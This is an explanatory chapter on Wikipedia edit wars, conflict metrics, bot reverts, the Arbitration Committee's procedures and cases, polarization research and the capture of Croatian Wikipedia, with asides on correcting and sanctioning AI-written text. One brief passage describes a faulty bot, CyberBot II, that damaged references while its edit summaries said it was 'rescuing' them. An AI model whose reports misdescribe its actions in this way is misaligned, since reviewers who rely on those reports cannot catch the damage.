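Four editors took part, so *M* = 4 × (10 + 3) = 52. The researchers treat an article as controversial when *M* is above about 1,000, so this dispute is minor. If there had been 20 editors, and dropping the top pair had left ten pairs with a value of 20 each, *M* would be 20 × (10 × 20) = 4,000.

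The researchers leave out the top pair because two stubborn people can fight over an article that nobody else disputes. If Anna and Ben had each made 600 edits and were the only ones fighting, including their pair would give *M* = 2 × 600 = 1,200, and the article would count as controversial, whereas excluding it gives *M* = 0.

Yasseri and colleagues checked the scores against human judgments in six languages and found that *M* did better than other measures. According to *Modeling Social Dynamics in a Collaborative Environment* (2014), an independent study also ranked it among the most reliable ways to find very controversial articles. Ren and colleagues report that programs combining several signals do better than mutual reverts alone. *M* misses some fights because an editor who restores most of an old version but changes a word leaves no exact match, and arguments that stay on the talk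 page don't affect the score.

### How edit wars end, or don't

Most Wikipedia articles are peaceful, including those on pumpkins and Benjamin Franklin. Of the 3.2 million articles on the English Wikipedia in January 2010, only about 12,000 had conflict scores above 1,000, and fewer than 100 scored above a million.

By following *M* as the edits to an article accumulate, Yasseri and colleagues sorted the controversial articles into three patterns:

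- **Consensus.** The score rises slowly, then quickly, and then levels off as editors stop undoing each other's work.
- **A series of temporary consensuses.** The score levels off, but a new fight starts later, and this happens repeatedly. In 44 articles about settled facts and concepts, where news was unlikely to be the cause, fights came about 1,300 edits apart on average.
- **Never-ending wars.** The score keeps climbing and editors never settle on a text, even for a while.

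Most controversial articles fit either the first or the last pattern. Consensus becomes rarer as scores rise, and above about a million the only pattern is never-ending war.

On many articles, the five most active pairs of editors accounted for more than half of the score. Blocking or restraining a few editors might end those fights, but it would help much less with the never-ending wars, where new editors keep replacing the old ones.

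The researchers also read some of the arguments on talk pages. Their impression, based on reading rather than a count, was that the most active editors hardly ever changed their minds. Debates rarely ended on their merits, and more often stopped because outsiders stepped in, people got tired or one side clearly outnumbered the other. This is a reason to doubt that a talk page alone can stop an edit war. Hungarian editors mostly fought on the article itself without discussing it.

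### Why new editors restart old fights

*Opinions, Conflicts and Consensus* (Török, Iñiguez and colleagues, 2012) offers an explanation of why so many edit wars end, even if editors on a contested page rarely persuade each other. It uses a computer simulation in which editors change an article and the article also changes their opinions.

Each simulated editor has an opinion, *x*, between 0 and 1, and the article has a position, *A*, on the same scale. For Anna and Ben, 0 could mean that the UN has been a success and 1 that it has failed. Editors influence each other directly only when their opinions are close. In the main simulations, two editors whose opinions were within 0.2 of each other both moved to the midpoint. This rule alone usually produces one large mainstream group and two small groups at the extremes, and the three groups no longer affect each other.

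Editors also interact with the article. If an editor's opinion, *x*, is further from the article's position, *A*, than their tolerance, *ε*, they move the article a fraction *μ* of the way toward *x*. Otherwise, they leave the article alone and move their opinion the same fraction of the way toward *A*.

For example, let *ε* be 0.2 and *μ* be 0.1, and start the article at 0.5. Anna's opinion is 0.9, which is too far away for her to accept the text, so she edits it and it moves to 0.54. Ben's opinion is 0.4, which is close enough for him to accept the text, so he leaves it alone and his own opinion moves slightly toward it, to 0.414. Anna has influenced Ben through the article, even though their opinions are too far apart for them to influence each other in conversation.

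With a fixed group of editors, the simulation always ends in consensus. The editor with the most extreme opinion eventually happens to edit several times in a row and moves the article close enough to their own view to tolerate it. That editor's opinion then starts to move toward the article, so the range of opinions shrinks a little. This can repeat until everybody tolerates the text. It may take a very long time, and under some settings the wait grows exponentially with the number of editors.

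The result changes when new people with random opinions replace some of the old ones. If *ε* is below 0.5, no article can be within everybody's tolerance, because the range of opinions that can accept it is narrower than the whole scale. Sooner or later somebody arrives who can't accept the text and edits it, and the fight restarts. If newcomers are rare, the group has time to settle between fights and there are long periods of peace, but if they arrive faster than the group can settle, the conflict never stops. The size of the existing group makes little difference to how fragile its agreement is.

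These outcomes resemble the three patterns in Wikipedia's real edit wars only in their general shape. The simulated editors have no sources, no policies and no three-revert rule, and opinions in real disputes rarely fit on a single scale. Newcomers to a real article don't have random opinions either, since many come because something in the news has annoyed them. Török and colleagues call their work a first step. Still, it suggests that keeping new accounts off a page can help even when they have broken no rules, because it slows arrivals and gives the people already there time to finish, but it also keeps out newcomers who are right.

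### When software bots revert each other

Some of Wikipedia's editors are bots, programs that do repetitive jobs such as fixing links and removing vandalism. Bots also revert each other's edits, and researchers have disagreed about whether these reverts count as conflict.

*Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2016) studied 13 language editions of Wikipedia from 2001 to 2010. On the English edition, the average bot reverted other bots 105 times over the decade, while the average human reverted other humans three times. Bots took longer than humans to respond, typically about a month, and were more likely to revert each other back and forth, sometimes for years. The researchers blamed a lack of coordination between the people who run bots. Bots also edit far more than people do, and reverts make up a smaller share of their edits. The researchers thought the conflict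 had probably ended by 2013, when Wikipedia moved the links between its language editions to a central database.

Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, repeated the analysis with newer data from seven editions and then examined what the bots were doing. One supposed fight took place on a page that forwards readers to the article on relations between Japan and the United States. In 2009 a human editor added spaces around the dash in the article's title, and a bot called Xqbot updated the forwarding page. Seven months later another human removed the spaces, and DarknessBot changed the forwarding page back. This counts as a revert because DarknessBot restored the earlier version exactly, but both bots were running the same code and doing the same job.

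Repairs to forwarding pages and to links between languages made up 95.8% of bot-on-bot reverts in articles. Other bots add a notice when an administrator protects a page and remove it when the protection ends, most often after 7 or 30 days, which also looks like a revert. Geiger and Halfaker used the bots' edit summaries to sort the reverts and checked samples by hand. They concluded that at most 4% were real conflicts, and more likely about 0.5%. Both were longtime Wikipedia editors and had worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, so they weren't disinterested, but they published their data and code. Their explanation is more convincing because it accounts for what the edits did.

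They did find some real fights between bots. For over two years before anybody noticed, Mathbot wrote links in a longer form and FrescoBot shortened them, including 41 times on one page. In July 2016, a fault made CyberBot II remove parts of references that it was supposed to repair. AnomieBOT kept restoring them, and the two made 396 reverts across 15 pages, including 41 on one article in four days. Throughout, CyberBot II described its edits as "rescuing" sources in its edit summaries. This matters for overseeing automated text because a reviewer who read only the summaries would have approved the damage.

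Human editors resolved both conflicts by contacting the people who ran the bots. They could reach these operators because Wikipedia generally requires each bot to have a known one. Bots also generally need prior approval for each task, and any administrator can block one that malfunctions.

### Correcting text that nobody else can see

A revert only works on a single, lasting text that everybody sees. When Ben removes Anna's sentence, it disappears for every reader, and Anna can see that it has gone. Grokipedia has such a text, so somebody could in principle revert changes to it, even if readers can only add suggestions to a queue.

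A chatbot's answers don't last in this way. If Ben objects to what it tells him about the United Nations, he can get a better paragraph, but only in his own conversation. To correct the claim for everyone, somebody has to change what produces the answers:

- **The sources.** If the chatbot looks things up before answering, an editor can correct the page that it uses. This is an ordinary edit, and others can revert it, but it only helps with answers that draw on that page.
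- **The instructions.** Companies give their models standing instructions in plain text. A company can keep a history of them and restore an old version quickly. But an instruction written to fix one sentence may also change unrelated answers.
- **The model itself.** Developers can train it further to answer differently. If that goes badly they can return to an earlier saved version, but they then lose every other improvement made since.

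It is also harder to tell whether a correction to a chatbot has worked. Anyone can check that a sentence is gone from an article, but testing a chatbot means asking the question many times, in different wordings, and comparing the answers from before and after the change.

In the simulation by Török and colleagues, simulated editors reached agreement because they all had to deal with the same article, including those whose opinions were too far apart for them to influence each other in conversation. The simulation didn't cover chatbots, but it suggests by analogy that users who each get their own answer also lose this way of reaching agreement. The closest thing they have to a shared text is the chatbot's instructions and sources. If people with opposed views could edit those, they would need a limit on reverts at least as much as Wikipedia's editors do, because each change could affect answers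 to thousands of people before anyone undid it.

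## Arbitration and the power to sanction editors

A revert limit restrains Ben for a day, and a first block for edit warring is usually short. If he carries on each time he returns, other editors may want to ban him permanently from the subject or the site. Sometimes they can do this by a community decision. *An exclusive club* (Bri, Smallbones and colleagues, 2026) reports that they banned Larry Sanger, Wikipedia's co-founder and critic, this way in July 2026. But if Ben has enough friends to prevent an agreement, the dispute may go to the Arbitration Committee.

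Jimmy Wales created Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee in December 2003 to take over the job of banning people, which he called "difficult and painful and regrettable". In the early years he appointed its members, generally choosing those who did best in an advisory vote. It now has 15 members, and editors elect some of them each year. Under the election rules, voting lasts 14 days and follows a five-day pause. Editors may publish guides recommending candidates, and election commissioners settle disputes about the guides.

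### From request to final decision

Suppose Carla asks the committee to deal with Ben. She has 500 words to show that the dispute needs arbitrators, including links to specific edits as preliminary evidence of wrongdoing. According to Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee party guide, the committee normally declines disputes that have skipped the earlier steps, but it makes exceptions for some misconduct by administrators.

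The arbitrators then vote on whether to hear the case. Under Wikipedia's arbitration procedures, a request needs either an absolute majority of the active arbitrators who haven't stepped aside, or at least four more votes to accept than to decline. If 12 arbitrators are available, seven votes to accept are always enough, and so are six if only two arbitrators vote to decline. The case can open once at least 48 hours have passed since the filing and 24 hours since the request reached the threshold. The committee can also deal with a simple matter by passing a motion instead of opening a full case.

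In a full case, the parties and other editors post evidence on a public page. On a second page, the workshop, they analyze it and suggest what the committee should decide. These pages can get crowded. *Canceling Disputes* (2023), a study of the committee by the Oxford legal scholar Florian Grisel, mentions a dispute over drug prices in which 30 editors made statements before the case had properly begun. One arbitrator compared the workshop to "having a philosophical discussion in a middle of a riot".

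One or more arbitrators draft a proposed decision, which has four parts. In Ben's case they might look like this:

- **Principles:** editors may not use second accounts to make it look as if they have support.
- **Findings of fact:** Ben did this on four occasions, with links to the edits.
- **Remedies:** Ben may not edit anything about the United Nations.
- **Enforcement:** if he does, an administrator may block him.

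The arbitrators vote on each proposal, and a clerk, a volunteer who assists the committee, lists those that pass. Remedies range from a warning to a ban from the whole site, and include admonishments, bans on interacting with a particular person, limits on certain kinds of editing, and topic bans like Ben's. The committee can also remove an administrator's extra powers but let them stay on as an ordinary editor.

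If Ben thinks the decision is wrong, he can ask for an amendment, but only from the same committee. The committee isn't bound by strict rules of evidence. One of its clerks has written that the parties have no rights and no due process, and an arbitrator told Grisel that the committee was more like "a field court martial" than a supreme court.

The decision would not settle whether the article should call the UN's record a failure. The committee leaves such questions to editors, even when the stakes are much higher. In July 2024, after two months of debate, editors renamed the article on allegations of genocide in Gaza to "Gaza genocide". Wales said in November 2025 that the article was one of the worst he had seen in a long time. He argued this on its talk page, and other editors criticized him for it.

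Hoffman and Mehra, two American law professors who analyzed the committee's early cases, found that it generally ruled on conduct rather than content, and that its remedies tended to match the kind of misconduct it had found. Judging conduct can still require looking at content, though. Arbitrators treat misrepresenting a source as misconduct, a position they confirmed in a 2023 case about Jewish history in Poland. To decide whether an editor has misrepresented a book, they have to check what it says, but they don't have to decide whether it is right.

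### Extra powers over whole subjects

A full case takes weeks and deals with a handful of people. On some subjects, new people keep joining the same dispute, and the committee can't hold a case about each of them. It can instead designate the subject as a contentious topic, which gives every uninvolved administrator extra powers there.

Wikipedia's contentious topics procedure lets administrators restrict either an editor or a page. An administrator could ban one editor from editing about a contentious topic, or limit everyone on one article to a single revert a day. Each topic is defined broadly, so a paragraph about Gaza in an article on a football club would fall under the rules for the Arab–Israeli conflict.

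An administrator acting alone can use only a standard set of measures, including blocks of up to a year, topic bans, revert limits and page protection. A group of administrators can impose any other reasonable measure that is necessary and proportionate, but they must first discuss it for at least 24 hours and reach rough agreement at a noticeboard for enforcing arbitration decisions. According to Wikipedia's general sanctions page, administrators may restrict only editors who already know about the designation, so they generally give editors a standard notice first.

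The regime is fast, and it puts a lot of trust in individual administrators. One volunteer can remove a persistent nuisance from a contentious topic in an afternoon, whereas on an ordinary page that person can exhaust everybody before a decision arrives. The volunteer can also make a mistake in acting so quickly. Ben could appeal to the committee, but he would stay off the subject while he waited.

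### Blocking an organization: Scientology, 2009

The committee's fourth case about Scientology, in 2009, involved people who edited articles about the Church of Scientology from its own computers. Accounts are easy to replace, and when several share a connection, outsiders can't tell whether they belong to one person, a group of colleagues or a team with instructions. So the committee stopped trying to identify individuals and blocked every internet address that the church or its associates owned or operated, "broadly interpreted". People could apply for an exemption to edit from those addresses.

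The ban had little precedent and made international news. The committee lifted it in 2022 because there had been no recent disruption. That is only weak evidence that the ban worked, since church members could always have edited from home and the organization may have lost interest over 13 years. The ban did remove the most convenient way for the church to edit as an organization.

The remedy was also crude because it stopped church employees even from fixing typos in unrelated articles. The committee accepted this because the organization controlled the addresses and could answer for how anyone used them.

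### The Israel–Palestine cases

The Israeli–Palestinian conflict has kept the arbitrators busier than any other subject. They heard cases about it in 2008, 2009 and 2015, which produced the topic's two best-known rules. Each editor can make only one revert a day on a page, which slows down edit wars. Editors also need an account at least 30 days old with at least 500 edits, which is meant to keep out throwaway accounts and people who come only to fight.

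The 500-edit rule reduces the flow of newcomers, which determined whether a fight could ever end in the simulation by Török and colleagues. But someone determined to join in can reach the threshold by making 500 trivial edits elsewhere, and the committee later accused some editors of encouraging others to do so. The World Jewish Congress has complained that the rule shuts out many Israelis who know a lot about the subjects of these articles, though it presumably shuts out knowledgeable Palestinians too.

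By the fourth case, *Palestine-Israel articles 4* (2019), editors had told the Arbitration Committee that they found the accumulated rules confusing, according to the committee's proposed decision.

The fifth case followed a surge of editing after the October 7 attacks and the start of the Gaza war. According to Bri's (2024) *Palestine-Israel articles 5*, the evidence editors submitted included an analysis of 12 tortuous discussions on the Zionism talk page as a "microcosm" of the wider trouble. The committee closed the case on January 23, 2025, and banned eight editors from the subject. Press reports described six as pro-Palestinian and two as pro-Israeli. The Times of Israel's *Edit wars over Israel spur rare ban of 8 Wikipedia editors* lists misconduct including repeated reverting, personal insults, misrepresenting sources, and closing a debate single-handedly to lock in a change.

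The arbitrators voted 8–6 against an immediate site ban for one editor. They instead imposed a suspended ban, which allowed them to ban the editor quickly if a complaint came in over the next 12 months.

The arbitrators also invented a remedy for people who edit about little besides the conflict. According to *Palestine-Israel articles 5 has closed* (Bri, 2025), in any 30-day period an editor under this restriction may make no more than a third of their edits to pages in the conflict area, counting articles, drafts and the talk pages of both. To make 200 edits there, an editor would need to make at least 400 elsewhere. The restriction makes it harder to focus on the conflict but forces nobody out, and an editor who has to work on other subjects may find it easier to cooperate with people there. It has the same weakness as the 500-edit rule, since 200 edits that each fix a comma on unrelated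 pages would raise the limit by 100.

Some of the worst conduct happens where other editors can't see it. In early 2024 the committee banned three editors over a pro-Israeli campaign coordinated outside Wikipedia, and that December it banned two pro-Palestinian editors and restricted three others for canvassing. In April 2025 it banned two more after reviewing a 244-page dossier about the group Tech for Palestine, which had used the chat service Discord. According to Jewish Journal's *Wikipedia's Supreme Court Bans Two Editors for Offsite Misconduct* (2025), some editors called the decision slow and "toothless". Arbitrators often have to consider such evidence in private because it can reveal people's identities, so everyone else has to take the findings partly on trust.

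In 2026 the committee banned two veteran editors from the entire site. JNS's *Wikipedia banning two anti-Israel editors a 'significant step,' expert says* reports a 7–5 vote in January to ban Iskandar323, who had repeatedly broken an earlier topic ban. On April 28 the committee voted 12–0 to ban M.Bitton, who had made more than 64,000 edits. One arbitrator called M.Bitton's conduct "deeply corrosive to the collaborative environment". Both editors can appeal after a year.

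Banning an editor leaves the editor's work in place. In October 2026 the Anti-Defamation League, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, published *Damage Done*, a report criticizing Wikipedia for leaving banned editors' work unreviewed. It found that 91% of one banned editor's changes were still there, according to The Yeshiva World's *Wikipedia Bias*. The league is a party to this dispute, since Wikipedia's editors declared it a generally unreliable source on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict in 2024. The 91% is also hard to interpret without knowing how much of a comparable editor's work survives. Many of those changes may have been routine, and opponents could have reverted the others. But the general complaint is fair, because the committee decides who may edit and nobody is assigned to check the articles a banned editor has slanted.

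The committee has kept the articles open to editing by people on both sides, but it has not ended the disputes, and the subject still produces new cases after 18 years. Those cases don't necessarily mean that arbitration has failed, because any institution would struggle with a subject where each new war brings new editors and new grievances from outside. Nobody can say how the articles would look without the committee's rules, since the rules apply to the whole area at once and leave no articles for comparison.

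### Does standing in the community decide cases?

People who lose at arbitration often say it was because the other side had more friends. Grisel tested this claim on all 524 cases the committee decided between February 2004 and July 2020. He measured each party's standing by counting their edits to the pages where editors discuss Wikipedia's rules and governance, and to those pages' talk pages. He then ranked the committee's remedies by severity and compared severity with standing.

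Editors with higher standing tended to get lighter remedies, on a scale from admonishments to site bans. Grisel left warnings and the removal of administrator powers out of this pattern. Only administrators can lose those powers, and they nearly always have high standing. Warnings went mostly to editors with low standing, perhaps because veterans rarely need to be told the rules.

Grisel acknowledges two possible explanations for the pattern. The committee may be lenient with well-connected people, or experienced editors may know the rules better and commit lesser offenses. His figures can't separate these explanations because they don't compare people who did the same thing. The edit counts could also mislead, because they come from a website that displays an editor's running total. If Grisel used totals from after the cases ended, bans would have kept the banned editors' counts low by preventing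 further edits.

To choose between the explanations, Grisel interviewed 28 people, including current and former arbitrators and editors whom the committee had sanctioned. Several described "unblockables", veterans whom nobody manages to punish. Some arbitrators agreed, though they lack the losing parties' obvious motive to say so. One said that the committee gives longtime contributors more leeway. Another described weighing whether a person was a net benefit to the encyclopedia. Grisel concludes that the committee often tries to end a fight with the least social disruption, and punishing one isolated person causes less disruption than punishing ten connected ones. In its own guide, the committee says it aims to "break the back" of a dispute.

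Narayan and colleagues (2024), in *Conflict and Control*, studied an earlier stage, when the committee decides whether to accept a case. They collected 1,483 proposed cases from 2004 to 2023, including those the committee turned down, and measured stature by an editor's role, length of service and number of edits. The filer's stature was associated with the chance that the committee accepted the request. Participants in the deliberations were also far more experienced than the average editor. Again, the association may arise because veterans write better requests or know which disputes aren't worth filing.

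Sneha Narayan's later study, *Centralization and the Impact of Community Stature on English Wikipedia's Dispute Resolution Process* (2025), analyzed 203 cases from 2008 to 2024 and found that editors with higher stature got more warnings and less experienced ones got more bans. This supports Grisel's finding on bans but seems to contradict his finding that warnings went to people of low standing. Narayan and Grisel may have classified remedies differently. If Narayan counted admonishments as warnings, for example, most of the contradiction would disappear.

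In a 2017 study, the sociologist Piotr Konieczny found that the committee's decisions were mostly unaffected by nationality, activity, experience or a wish to avoid conflict, although shortage of time mattered much more than it does in ordinary courts. These factors seem to describe the arbitrators, while Grisel and Narayan studied the editors whose cases they heard. If so, the findings are compatible. Suppose that all 15 arbitrators would warn Anna, who has 20,000 edits and many friends, but would ban Ben for the same offense. Their votes would not vary with their nationality or experience, so a study of arbitrators' backgrounds would find nothing wrong, even though the editors' standing had determined the penalty.

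The evidence makes some favoritism likely, mainly because arbitrators admitted to it, but nobody has measured how much there is. Researchers could begin to measure it by comparing what happened to editors with long and short records who committed the same well-defined offense, such as breaking a topic ban.

### Whom could a panel sanction when a model is the author?

Arbitration works on people who want to keep editing, because an editor may behave better for fear of a ban. A model has no standing to lose, and if it writes the whole encyclopedia, it would be very hard to block because no other author would be left to do the work.

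The panel could still impose something like a topic ban by requiring the company to stop the model from writing about a subject, or to have people approve its text on that subject. But the sanction would fall on the company, much as the 2009 block fell on the church and not on whoever was typing. The company can change the model, and it has money and a reputation to lose. A panel could also sanction a user who had deliberately steered the model into writing falsehoods, though that would do nothing about errors the model makes without such steering.

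Some of the committee's standards of conduct could apply to a model with little change. A panel could check whether the model's cited sources support its sentences, whether it invents references, and whether it restores a claim after someone has shown it to be false. The panel could do this without deciding whether the United Nations has failed. But a slanted choice between "but" and "only" would pass these checks. On Wikipedia, Ben would edit the sentence. Where readers can't edit, the panel would have to either rule on content, which the Arbitration Committee has avoided for over 20 years, or leave the sentence to the company.

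Complaints about a chatbot would also be harder to bring. Carla could build her case against Ben from a public list of everything he had done, but a chatbot's user has only one conversation, and a single bad answer doesn't show a pattern. Complainants would need access to logs, or at least the right to have someone test the model with many versions of the same question. If the panel could choose its cases, it would also have to check whether it was accepting them more readily from well-known complainants.

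Ben has to follow the committee's decisions because administrators, who are volunteers like him, will block him if he doesn't. An AI company's own engineers control its model, so an outside panel's power over the company depends on the company's prior agreement or on the law, as it does for the bodies that already hear complaints about AI-made or other published material.

Meta's Oversight Board, which began taking cases in 2020, relies on Meta's agreement. Meta set it up and pays for it through a trust. People who have exhausted Meta's own appeals can ask the board to review a decision about a post on Facebook, Instagram or Threads, and Meta can also refer cases. Meta must follow the board's ruling on whether a post stays up unless doing so would break the law, but it only has to respond publicly to the board's recommendations about its rules. The board gets hundreds of thousands of appeals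 a year and decides a few dozen.

Several of those decisions have concerned manipulated media. In February 2024 the board let Meta leave up a misleading video of President Biden, because Meta's rule covered only videos made with AI and this one had been edited without it. The board also called the rule incoherent, and within months Meta said it would label a wider range of altered media. That July the board ruled that two AI-made nude images resembling female public figures, one from India and one from the United States, should both come down. In the Indian case, Meta had automatically closed a user's report without anyone reviewing it. So the board has got results through recommendations as well as binding rulings. But it was set up to judge what people post on Meta's platforms, not what Meta's own chatbot tells someone in private.

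In the European Union, users can also take disputes over platforms' moderation decisions to certified settlement bodies outside the courts. Platforms have to engage with these bodies in good faith, but the bodies have no legal power to impose a settlement.

Data protection authorities have much stronger powers over a narrower subject. Under European law they can order a company to correct or erase false information about an identifiable person and fine it up to 4% of its worldwide turnover. In March 2025 the privacy group noyb complained to Norway's authority that ChatGPT had falsely described a Norwegian man as convicted of murdering his children. By then the chatbot had begun searching the web for information about people and no longer repeated the story, but noyb argued that the false claim might remain in the model.

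Anna and Ben couldn't use that route, because the United Nations isn't a person. The nearest existing model for their complaint may be a press regulator. Britain's Independent Press Standards Organisation, whose members have agreed by contract to obey it, can require a newspaper to publish a correction and can decide where it appears. Its code requires accuracy but lets newspapers take sides as long as they distinguish comment from fact. A body with similar powers over a standing AI encyclopedia could require the correction of a false figure for the number of wars, though it would probably leave the "but" unchanged.

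## When opposing editors improve an article, and when one camp takes over

The Arbitration Committee handles the worst disputes. On most articles, editors with opposing politics work on the same text without going to the committee, and there is some evidence that their disagreement improves the article. But sometimes one side gains control of a group of articles, or even a whole language edition, and its opponents can no longer correct what it writes.

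### Inferring editors' politics from their edits

The best-known evidence that disagreement helps comes from *The wisdom of polarized crowds* (Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2019). It used a December 2016 copy of the English Wikipedia to study about 21,000 articles on American politics, 162,000 on social issues such as homelessness, and 50,000 on science.

Most editors don't announce their politics, so the researchers inferred them from what people chose to edit. Wikipedia sorts its articles into categories, including one for liberalism in the United States and one for conservatism. An editor who wrote mostly in the conservative category counted as conservative. The formula was:

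*p* = (*X* + *a*) / (*K* + *a* + *b*)

*X* is the amount of text, in bytes, that the editor added to conservative articles, and *K* is the amount added to conservative and liberal articles together. The constants *a* and *b* pull the scores of editors with few edits toward the middle. The researchers rescaled *p* to run from −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative).

Suppose that *a* and *b* are both 1,000. Carla has added 3,000 bytes to conservative articles and 1,000 to liberal ones. Her *p* is 4,000/6,000, or 0.67, and her score on the stretched scale is 0.33. Dev has added 100 bytes to one conservative article and nothing else. His score is only 0.05, which is sensible because one small edit is weak evidence of someone's politics.

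An article's polarization is the variance of its editors' scores, meaning the average squared distance from the group's mean. It is 0 when all the editors have the same score and reaches its maximum of 1 when half are at −1 and half at +1.

To measure quality, the researchers used software that Wikimedia staff had trained on articles graded by editors. It assigns one of six grades, from "stub" to "featured article", based only on the article and not on who wrote it. Its grade matches that of human editors 62.9% of the time and is within one grade of theirs 90.7% of the time.

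### What an ordinary difference in polarization does

More polarized groups had better articles on all three kinds of subject. Shi and colleagues controlled for the article's length, its numbers of edits and editors, the editors' experience, and how far the group leaned to one side on average. A one-unit increase in polarization multiplied the odds of a higher grade by 18.57 for political articles, 2.06 for social issues and 1.90 for science. (A table in an earlier version has slightly different figures, 18.88 for politics and 1.79 for science.)

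The 18-fold increase is less dramatic than it sounds because it corresponds to a one-unit rise in polarization, which is the entire scale, from a group that agrees completely to one split between the two extremes. Hardly any real group comes close to that split. Across the three sets of articles, polarization averaged 0.074, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much groups typically differ) of 0.048.

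A group split evenly between editors at −0.27 and +0.27 has roughly average polarization. Moving the two halves out to −0.35 and +0.35 adds about one standard deviation. To find the effect on the odds, we can raise each published figure to the power of 0.048:

| Articles | Odds multiplied by, for one unit | Odds multiplied by, for one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 18.57 | 1.15 |
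| Social issues | 2.06 | 1.04 |
| Science | 1.90 | 1.03 |

This calculation assumes that the researchers put the variance into their model without rescaling it, as their phrase "a 1-unit increase" suggests. About 8% of the political articles had one of the top two grades. If an article had an 8% chance of such a grade, a 15% increase in the odds would raise that chance to a little over 9%. The association is real but modest on political subjects, and very small elsewhere.

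The researchers also tried a less crude way of scoring political alignment. The article on Reagan belongs to the conservative category, but people from both sides edit it, so editing it is weak evidence of anyone's views. When they rescored articles according to who edited them, the Reagan article's score dropped from 1 to 0.014. With the new scores, the association between polarization and quality became stronger. In the main analysis, groups that leaned to one side on average had also produced worse articles, but that result disappeared with the new scores. So the evidence that a spread of views helps is stronger than the evidence that the two sides need to be evenly matched.

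### Longer arguments about fewer things

Shi and colleagues also found that talk page discussions in the most polarized third of groups covered a 5.6% narrower range of subjects than those in the least polarized third, but used a 23.4% more varied vocabulary. The polarized groups argued at greater length and described the same subjects in competing terms, yet software for detecting harassment rated their comments as less hostile.

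These groups cited Wikipedia's policies more often, especially the ones on neutrality and original research. De Kock and Vlachos found that disputes tended to escalate when editors cited policies at each other, but they studied discussions that had already become disputes, while Shi and colleagues compared whole talk pages, most of them quiet. Both findings can be true, because citing a policy can help two people narrow down a disagreement but can also annoy someone who has just lost an argument.

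James Evans, one of the researchers, gives Wikipedia's rules much of the credit. Editors can appeal to guidelines and "they rely on the laws of the community", he told the University of Chicago for *Politically polarized teams produce better work, analysis of Wikipedia finds*. The team's own model only weakly supports this. Citing policies accounted for about 6% of the link between polarization and quality, compared with 37% for keeping the debate to fewer subjects. But counting citations probably understates the rules' effect, since editors also follow rules without mentioning them.

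In a survey, one editor recalled an intense conflict on a page about homosexuality and admitted that it had improved the article. But lone editors who tried to correct articles controlled by a like-minded group had much nastier conflicts, which often ended in bans.

### How far to trust the result

Nobody assigned these editors to their groups. People who are willing to work with political opponents may be better editors who would have written good articles with anyone. The researchers acknowledge this and say that only experiments could settle the question.

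The measure of politics is also weak. The team asked 500 editors about their party and got 118 replies, but could use only 28 of them to check the scores. The correlation between score and party was 0.35, so party explained about 12% of the variation in the scores. In a second survey, on ideology, the correlation was 0.25 among 41 Americans, none of whom called themselves extremely conservative. The scores cover only 1.5% of the editors on social issues and 4.3% on science, because the rest had never edited a political article.

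For contested topics, the quality grade is probably the bigger problem. The software can recognize a long, well-organized article with plenty of references, but it doesn't check whether the references support the text or whether the article is fair. A thorough but slanted article could therefore get a high grade.

*Collective wisdom in polarized groups*, which combines a computer simulation with experiments on people across the political spectrum, found that polarization can either improve or damage a group's judgment. The outcome depends on who talks to whom and how each side expresses and responds to knowledge of the subject.

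### Bias falls slowly as more people edit

Greenstein and Zhu (2018), in *Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?*, matched 3,918 Wikipedia articles on American politics with articles on the same subjects in *Encyclopædia Britannica*, which experts write. They measured slant by searching both for 1,000 phrases that one party's politicians use more than the other's, such as "death tax", a Republican name for the estate tax. An article's slant is the direction its phrases lean, and its bias is the size of the lean in either direction.

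Wikipedia's articles leaned further toward the Democrats than Britannica's and were more biased overall. Much of the difference came from length. Wikipedia's articles averaged 4,113 words and Britannica's 1,778, and a longer article has more room for loaded phrases. Per word, Wikipedia was slightly less biased.

Articles with more revisions were closer to neutral, and the most heavily revised were about as neutral as Britannica's. But the improvement was slow, since doubling the number of revisions was associated with a fall in bias of only 0.01. Doubling an article's length was associated with a rise of 0.02, so an article that doubles in length needs about four times as many revisions to keep its bias the same. The average article in the sample had 1,924 revisions, which wasn't enough to remove its bias.

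An earlier paper by the same pair, *Open Content, Linus' Law, and Neutral Point of View*, found that most articles get little attention and change only mildly from their initial slant. Wikipedia's political coverage became less biased over its first decade, but according to *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (Johnson, Liou and colleagues, 2025), this happened particularly as editors created new articles and filled gaps. Those additions do little for someone reading a single neglected article.

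Counting phrases also doesn't distinguish a biased article from an accurate summary of sources that lean one way. Johnson and colleagues, several of whom work for the Wikimedia Foundation, warn that this makes an article's neutrality hard to assess from its text alone.

### How one group took over Croatian Wikipedia

Each language edition of Wikipedia has its own editors, who write their own rules and choose their own administrators. From at least 2011 to 2020, a small group of administrators ran the Croatian edition and used it to promote far-right accounts of history. For *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community*, Kharazian, Starbird and Hill (2023) interviewed 15 people, including editors from the Croatian and Serbian editions and volunteers and staff who work across Wikipedia, to find out how this happened and why the neighboring Serbian edition avoided it.

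Many linguists treat Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian as one language, and Wikipedia already had a joint Serbo-Croatian edition when separate national editions opened in 2002 and 2003. The Croatian and Serbian editions were attractive to nationalists because they had many more readers than the joint edition and their editors cared more about national history. One interviewee described the joint edition as a place for "outcasts".

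The Croatian edition's founders became much less active between 2005 and 2007, and a second generation of administrators replaced them. For a time, one of these administrators was practically the only active bureaucrat, the officer who can appoint and remove administrators. New people rose mainly through personal ties to this group.

Another administrator then built up a personal following and moved the real decisions to private channels on Discord and Telegram. According to a steward (an elected volunteer with powers across all editions), this administrator installed friendly administrators and two friendly checkusers. Checkusers can see the internet addresses behind accounts, so they would normally catch anyone using several accounts. One of the two eventually fabricated address data. The group also commonly used extra accounts to rig administrator elections.

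By then the group controlled who could hold office and who could investigate abuse, and it used these powers against its critics. Administrators blocked one editor for pointing out the site's far-right bias, citing a rule against hate speech. Another editor's additions on LGBT subjects were repeatedly removed over small points of language and style. The edition had no documented policy on blocking, and its page about administrators gave no procedure for removing one. Many editors gave up and left, which made the group's majority more secure.

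The article on Jasenovac, a concentration camp that Croatia's fascist Ustaše regime ran during the Second World War, clearly showed the results. From 2017 to 2020, the Croatian article called it a "collection and labor camp", while the English, French, German and Spanish editions called it a concentration and extermination camp. The Croatian article also gave the estimates of people who deny the killings the same weight as those of historians, which looked neutral because it represented both sides.

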